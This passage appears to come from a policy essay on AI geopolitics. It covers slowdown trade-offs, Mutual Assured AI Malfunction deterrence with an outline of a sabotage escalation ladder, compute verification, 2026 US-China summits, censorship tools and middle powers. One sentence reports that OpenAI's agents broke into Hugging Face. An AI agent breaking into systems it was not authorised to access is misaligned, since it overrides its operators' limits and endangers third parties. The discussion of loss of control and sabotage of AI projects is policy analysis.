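The invented figures in the earlier comparison of the two risks show how far a slowdown could raise the chance that an autocracy leads in AI before the total risk increased. In the pessimistic case, the risk from losing control was 10% and the autocratic risk was 7.2%, with a 40% chance that an autocracy leads. If pacing halved the risk from losing control to 5%, the total would fall unless the chance of an autocracy leading rose above 64%. In the cautious case, the total would fall even if an autocracy were certain to lead, because it would still be unlikely to dominate its rivals and last.

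However, if pacing reduced the risk from losing control only from 10% to 9%, a rise from 40% to 45% in the chance of an autocracy leading would cancel the benefit in the pessimistic case. These calculations also assume that an autocracy's chance of dominating its rivals stays the same, but a very long slowdown could give it a lead big enough to raise that chance. The worst kind of pacing therefore gives up months of lead without making AI much safer.

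Embedded evaluators and better security can reduce both risks. They slow development only slightly, and they make it harder for spies to steal a model or for insiders to give it hidden loyalties. A waiting period of a few months could also reduce both risks, provided that American laboratories keep a large advantage in compute and use the time to improve alignment and prevent others from copying their models.

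Slowing down lowers the risk of loss of control, but it starts to raise the risk of autocratic control when the delay is longer than the lead, or when China has pooled or bought enough chips to match an American laboratory. Someone who thinks loss of control is much the bigger danger could still find a further slowdown worthwhile. But the years-long slowdown that Lifland wants would be far safer if China slowed down too.

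## What could deterrence, agreements and defences do?

For China to slow down too, someone has to negotiate an agreement with it. Agreements, deterrence and defences can all work without democracies staying far ahead. Under deterrence, states threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate them with AI. Defences limit what an autocracy could do with strong AI after getting it. All three could make it harder for one country to rule the rest, but they offer much less to people who already live under an autocracy.

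### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed a system called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished.

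Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone had superhuman AI scientists might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. The rivals could not trust a promise never to use such weapons, so they would have a strong motive to stop that state. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the rivals would also have the means, because frontier AI needs datacentres too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

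The sabotage would start quietly and get worse if the rival carried on:

1. **Espionage.** Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. **Covert sabotage.** A bribed employee or a hacker corrupts the training data, or makes training runs fail in ways that look like ordinary engineering trouble.
3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers shut down a datacentre's cooling or the power station that supplies it.
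4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or drones destroy the datacentre.
5. **Wider threats.** The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The main trigger would be an *intelligence recursion*, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers.

If MAIM worked, it would stop whoever had the best AI from using it to dominate other countries, even if that was an American president who had overthrown the constitution. But it would also protect existing autocracies, because no democracy could gain the kind of advantage that Amodei hoped would lead to an "eternal 1991". And it wouldn't stop a government that used AI only to police its own citizens, since no foreign power would risk a war over that.

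### Could a rival see a bid coming?

Satellites can find a large datacentre, but they reveal little about what its computers are doing. Even the amount of computing is uncertain. Epoch AI's highest estimate for the Horinger site is about four times its lowest. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough for this kind of deterrence.

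AI development also has no event as clear as a missile launch for a rival to respond to. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI improves in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. AI systems already do a growing share of the research at American laboratories. If that share rose from 80% one month to 90% the next, the Chinese government would have to decide whether this was the increase it could not tolerate.

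Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague threats work, because a rival has little to gain from blacking out America in peacetime. A government that expected its survival to depend on AI would have much more reason to test how far it could go before provoking retaliation.

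The speed of a recursion also matters. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks one could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. If Abecassis is right, a government that took three months to notice, confirm the evidence and decide what to do would act too late.

MAIM also conflicts with other safety advice. Most people who worry about theft want laboratories to keep foreign spies out, but deterrence by sabotage works only if the spies can get in. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects against sabotage in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. China could see the security that would stop it from stealing a model as such an escalation.

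### Would the attacks work?

Destroying one datacentre would achieve little. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the largest, Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100 chips, and that Nvidia makes the equivalent of about 22 million H100s a year. At that rate, Nvidia could replace the datacentre's chips with about three weeks' production. Rebuilding the site and its power supply would take much longer, but the owner could rent space elsewhere in the meantime. Wildeford and Delaney add that a determined state could spread its training over many sites or put it in bunkers.

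In two comparable cases, sabotage delayed a nuclear programme without ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and then installed thousands more. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Saddam Hussein started a larger and more secret nuclear programme.

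Delaying a project may be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something better, and they compare MAIM to America's continuing efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. If two countries are six months apart, sabotage that delays the leader by a few months could remove most of its lead. But the United States and China have nuclear weapons with which to respond, which Iran and Iraq did not.

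MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a more basic assumption, that outsiders can observe some stage of progress and interrupt it in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. If better algorithms let someone build such a system with a modest number of chips, attackers would have no conspicuous target.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

A threat deters only if the other side thinks its enemy might carry it out. Let *p* be the chance that a rival's project would bring it dominance, *q* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *w* the chance that the attack would start a nuclear war. If *D* is how bad domination would be and *W* how bad nuclear war would be, attacking makes sense only when:

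*p* × *q* × *D* > *w* × *W*

Suppose a government thinks nuclear war and domination are equally bad, the project has a 20% chance of leading to domination, and an attack has a 50% chance of stopping it. The government should attack only if the chance of the attack causing nuclear war is below 10%. If it thinks nuclear war would be twice as bad as domination, the limit is 5%.

Covert sabotage can meet that test, since the victim may not realise what happened. A missile strike on Tennessee would almost certainly fail it, unless China's leaders were nearly sure they were about to lose everything. Wildeford and Delaney note that even a cyberattack might be too risky, because the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open the option of responding to cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. Threats near the bottom of the ladder are therefore the most believable, but the least likely to stop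 a well-funded project for long.

The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues raise a different problem. A state that gives up its project under threat loses roughly what it would lose if it went ahead and its rivals sabotaged the project, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push states towards slower, less alarming methods and make them spend money on protection, and that a state which ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. Their answer is a good reason to expect MAIM to slow a race, but it is less reassuring about a ruler who has decided to win whatever the consequences.

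### Attacking before it is too late

*p* rises as a project gets closer to success, and *q* falls as its owners protect it better. A rival that waits for proof may be too late to stop the project, so it has a reason to attack early, on poor evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the best models. They argue that the race itself creates this danger, and that clear warnings and regular talks would reduce it.

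Governments have gone to war for similar reasons. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, when Japan had less than two years' supply. Japan's leaders decided to fight before they became too weak, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December. American chip controls leave China in a much less desperate position, because its army and economy can run without Nvidia's newest chips. That could change if China's leaders came to believe that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

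Taiwan is the most likely place for such a war. China claims the island, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A blockade or invasion would cut off most of America's supply of new AI chips. This would hurt China less, since American rules already bar Chinese companies from buying the best chips for use in China.

But the chips already in American datacentres would keep working. A war would stop the American advantage from growing, but China would not overtake America for a long time because Huawei makes so few chips. Chips alone are therefore a poor reason to invade. The greater danger is that a government that already wanted Taiwan for other reasons would decide to invade because it feared falling permanently behind.

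### What could an agreement limit?

An agreement could remove some of this fear. The United States and China could cap the number of chips they use for AI research, limit the size of training runs, notify each other before large ones, or ban fully automated AI research until both know how to control it. Like MAIM, such limits would make it harder for anyone to gain a large enough lead to dominate the rest, but they would carry less risk of war. Each side would need to know that the other was complying.

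The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief, examines how parties to an AI agreement could check each other's compliance. Nobody can yet inspect a model's internal workings reliably enough to prove to a rival what it will do. Compute is easier to verify. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of it, large datacentres are hard to hide, and chips can be counted and access to them denied. Very few companies make the chips or own enough of them to train a frontier model.

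| Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human audits | Whether a developer follows agreed safety procedures | Auditors need access and some trust |
| Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips | The result of an agreed test, without revealing the model | Probably not secure against every state |
| Power meters and network monitors added to existing datacentres | How hard the chips work and how much data they exchange | Cannot show what the chips are calculating |
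| New chips with built-in verification | Potentially any property of a computation | Years away from wide use |
| Neutral datacentres that both sides build and guard | Sensitive computations in a place both trust | Both sides must agree to use them |

Network monitors can help inspectors tell whether a datacentre is training a model or serving customers. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange updates, while chips used to answer users' questions can work in much smaller groups. An inspection would be justified if a datacentre that was supposed to be serving customers had the traffic of a training run.

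The board also describes a reporting system that could start sooner. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the chips would check that the developer had done so before switching them on. This works best where developers rent their chips. A government with its own datacentre could cheat by not reporting it.

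Hidden chips are the main difficulty. SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have already moved roughly a million H100s' worth of chips into China. If inspectors missed as many chips as American customs officials apparently did, the hidden chips would have nearly as much computing power as Colossus 2. Putting them all in one place would require a power supply and cooling plant that satellites could see, and scattering them would make training harder. Cheating on that scale would therefore be risky but possible.

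Experts disagree widely about whether verification built into chips could satisfy rival states. The most optimistic told the board that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic said it could never work. Coefficient Giving alone committed much more than the optimists' estimate to AI safety and security in 2025, so it seems well worth finding out who is right.

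These measures would reveal little about repression. An inspector could know how many chips China had and where they were without knowing whether China was using them to read citizens' messages. The board also lists checks on whether an AI system is being used in a particular field, such as finance or the military. But a police state has strong reasons to refuse that kind of inspection, and its neighbours would gain little by insisting on it.

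### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. According to a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, the May visit helped bring AI into a more practical dialogue between the two governments, and the long-term prospects for cooperation are promising.

The September summit had the most concrete results. The United States and China created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications but made no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit*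 (2026) lists Taiwan and technology competition among the issues they left unresolved.

The incident channel could prevent a war when states are threatening to sabotage each other's AI, because it would let them explain accidents quickly. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing could easily have mistaken it for an attack by the American government.

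In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that Trump said the same day that he would not allow strong regulations designed to control AI.

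Bessent described a firmer understanding on weapons. He said Trump and Xi agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

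Even with perfect compliance, this rule would do little about autocratic control. It is meant to stop machines from starting a war by themselves. A dictator who ordered a robot army to attack would comply with it, because he would be the human involved. As Bessent described it, the rule covers major military operations, not police work.

### China's proposals, the UN and the Paris Call

China has offered its own plans for governing AI. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for AI to stay under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it, whatever its social system. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and any use of AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs. In 2025 Beijing also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai.

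Xi repeated the call for human control in Shenzhen, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Beijing's support for global rules serves its interests, because China is behind in chips and has the most to gain from rules against withholding them. The support might also be sincere, since a party that fears losing power has good reason to fear an AI that nobody controls.

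Al Jazeera reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries on 23 November to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. It could include the many countries that belong to no major AI agreement. But Guterres cannot impose a framework, and Trump had rejected global regulation four days earlier.

On 9 November a smaller group of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, moved first by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The company promises could still make a few frontier laboratories more open about accidents,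 but they don't restrain any autocracy.

### Would a deal protect dictators?

Critics of a bargain with Beijing can object to what Beijing is likely to demand. Under the principles in Xi's initiative, foreign AI companies would have to follow Chinese law in China, including censorship law, and other governments would have to stay out of China's internal affairs. If Washington accepted this in return for limits on dangerous AI, Americans would be safer from Chinese domination, but people in China would lose some outside support.

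The Cold War suggests that promises of non-interference bind less than they seem to. In May 1972, at the summit where they agreed to limit their nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union also signed a statement of principles that included non-interference. Less than three years later, Congress restricted trade with the Soviet Union because it would not let Jews and others emigrate freely. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Western governments accepted Europe's borders and again promised not to interfere, while the Soviet bloc promised to respect human rights. Critics called the Act a surrender, but dissidents in Moscow and Prague then used its text to press their governments to keep their promises.

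Negotiators could also leave the promise out. Two countries can count each other's chips without agreeing on anything about their police.

If every major power agreed to slow AI development, a world dictatorship might become less likely, but one-country dictatorships might last longer. Competition with foreign rivals limits how far a regime can weaken its own AI to keep it loyal. In a slowdown, the regime could constantly reset its AI and supervise it heavily without falling behind. It would also have more time to prepare for the ruler's death.

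That seems worth accepting if the agreement greatly reduces the chance of losing control of AI or of a nuclear war, because either would harm people in autocracies too, but only if its limits are more specific than "minimum guardrails". The strongest version of the agreement would also keep foreign societies free and visible to people in autocracies, because Caplan thought that seeing a better life abroad was what gradually weakened totalitarian regimes.

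### Protecting power grids and hospitals

If deterrence and agreements failed, other countries would have to live with an autocracy that had strong AI. Better-protected infrastructure would make it harder for the autocracy to turn its lead in AI into power over them. If it could not switch off a country's electricity, for example, it would have less to threaten that country with.

Ukraine provides the best evidence that defences can work. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people, and engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches manually. In April 2022, when the country was much better prepared, Ukrainian and foreign specialists stopped another attack on the grid before it caused a blackout. Human hackers carried out both attacks, so these cases show the value of preparation and manual controls more than the ability to withstand AI.

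AI can help defenders as well. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. But getting repairs installed is difficult. Power companies and hospitals use equipment for decades and often cannot turn it off to update it, whereas attackers can start using a new model to look for flaws on the day they get it. Defenders therefore need early access to the best models, which is easier to arrange for allies of the leading country than for everyone else.

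Infrastructure such as hospitals is one of the few areas where a country can spend heavily on defence without undermining deterrence. Protecting a hospital does not make rivals fear that they are running out of time to act, as building a bunker for an AI datacentre does.

### Getting past the censors

Tools that get round censorship act on a different step, where AI lets a regime keep power. They include virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide which sites a user visits, and satellite internet. These tools could help people learn about life elsewhere and organise before the police find out.

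The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested the first of these effects in a 2019 study. They gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. About half of the students did not use it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. But students who were also encouraged to visit foreign news sites for a few months kept reading them afterwards, learned more about politics, and became more sceptical of the government. A programme that only hands out VPNs is therefore likely to have little effect.

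Governments can also cut off internet access, as Iran did almost completely for about a week during protests in November 2019. An open-weight model could partly get round this because it can run on a computer with no connection. If it came from outside China, it would also answer many of the political questions that Chinese models refuse. Nobody has shown that access to such a model changes what people believe, and police who found it on a laptop might punish the laptop's owner.

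These tools will probably be most useful before a government automates its security forces, because reading uncensored news may lead soldiers to refuse to shoot but would not affect machines.

### What can middle powers bargain with?

Countries other than the United States and China could depend less on either. This would stop a leading country from dominating them by controlling the AI they use. It would also partly protect them if the American government stopped being democratic.

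Middle powers have more bargaining power than the quality of their own AI models suggests. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, a Dutch company makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. A leader in AI that lost access to all three would struggle to expand. Middle powers could offer steady supplies in return for guaranteed access to the best models, a role in inspecting datacentres, or a promise not to cut them off in a dispute.

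They have less computing power. All of them together have nearly as much as China, by RAND's figures. If they pooled it, it would be enough to run good open-weight models for their own governments and hospitals, but probably not enough to lead in AI.

It is doubtful that the chip suppliers could act together. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 shows the power and the limits of controlling something others need. Oil prices roughly quadrupled within months, but the exporters lifted the embargo in 1974 while Israel still held most of the land they wanted it to leave. The chip suppliers are weaker in one respect, since Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection and the Dutch chipmaking machines contain American parts. Their leverage would work better against China, or to get a fair share from Washington, than as a threat to an American government willing to withdraw its troops.

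### Could AI-enabled repression be a crime?

The treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC) already covers crimes against humanity, which include persecution and mass imprisonment as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A new offence could go further, for example by covering the use of AI to select people for detention because of their religion or opinions. It would aim to deter officials and suppliers from helping a regime make itself permanent.

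The International Criminal Court's record gives little reason to expect it to deter the rulers most people worry about. China, Russia and the United States are not members. In 2020 the court's prosecutor declined to investigate the treatment of the Uyghurs, mainly because most of the alleged crimes had happened inside China, where the court had no jurisdiction. The court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, but Mongolia, a member state, did not arrest him when he visited the following year.

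Police in Manila did arrest Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, in March 2025 and send him to The Hague over killings in his war on drugs. By then he had left office and fallen out with his successor. His example might deter a ruler who expects to lose power one day, but the rulers in this scenario expect to keep it permanently.

Prosecution is more likely to work against their suppliers. In 2021 French judges charged executives of Amesys with complicity in torture, over surveillance equipment the company had sold to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. No court could have had Gaddafi arrested while he ruled, but the executives lived in a country with independent courts. A regime that can build its own AI would not need such companies, but many governments that buy surveillance systems from abroad still do. Some of those suppliers are in democracies that could prosecute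 them.
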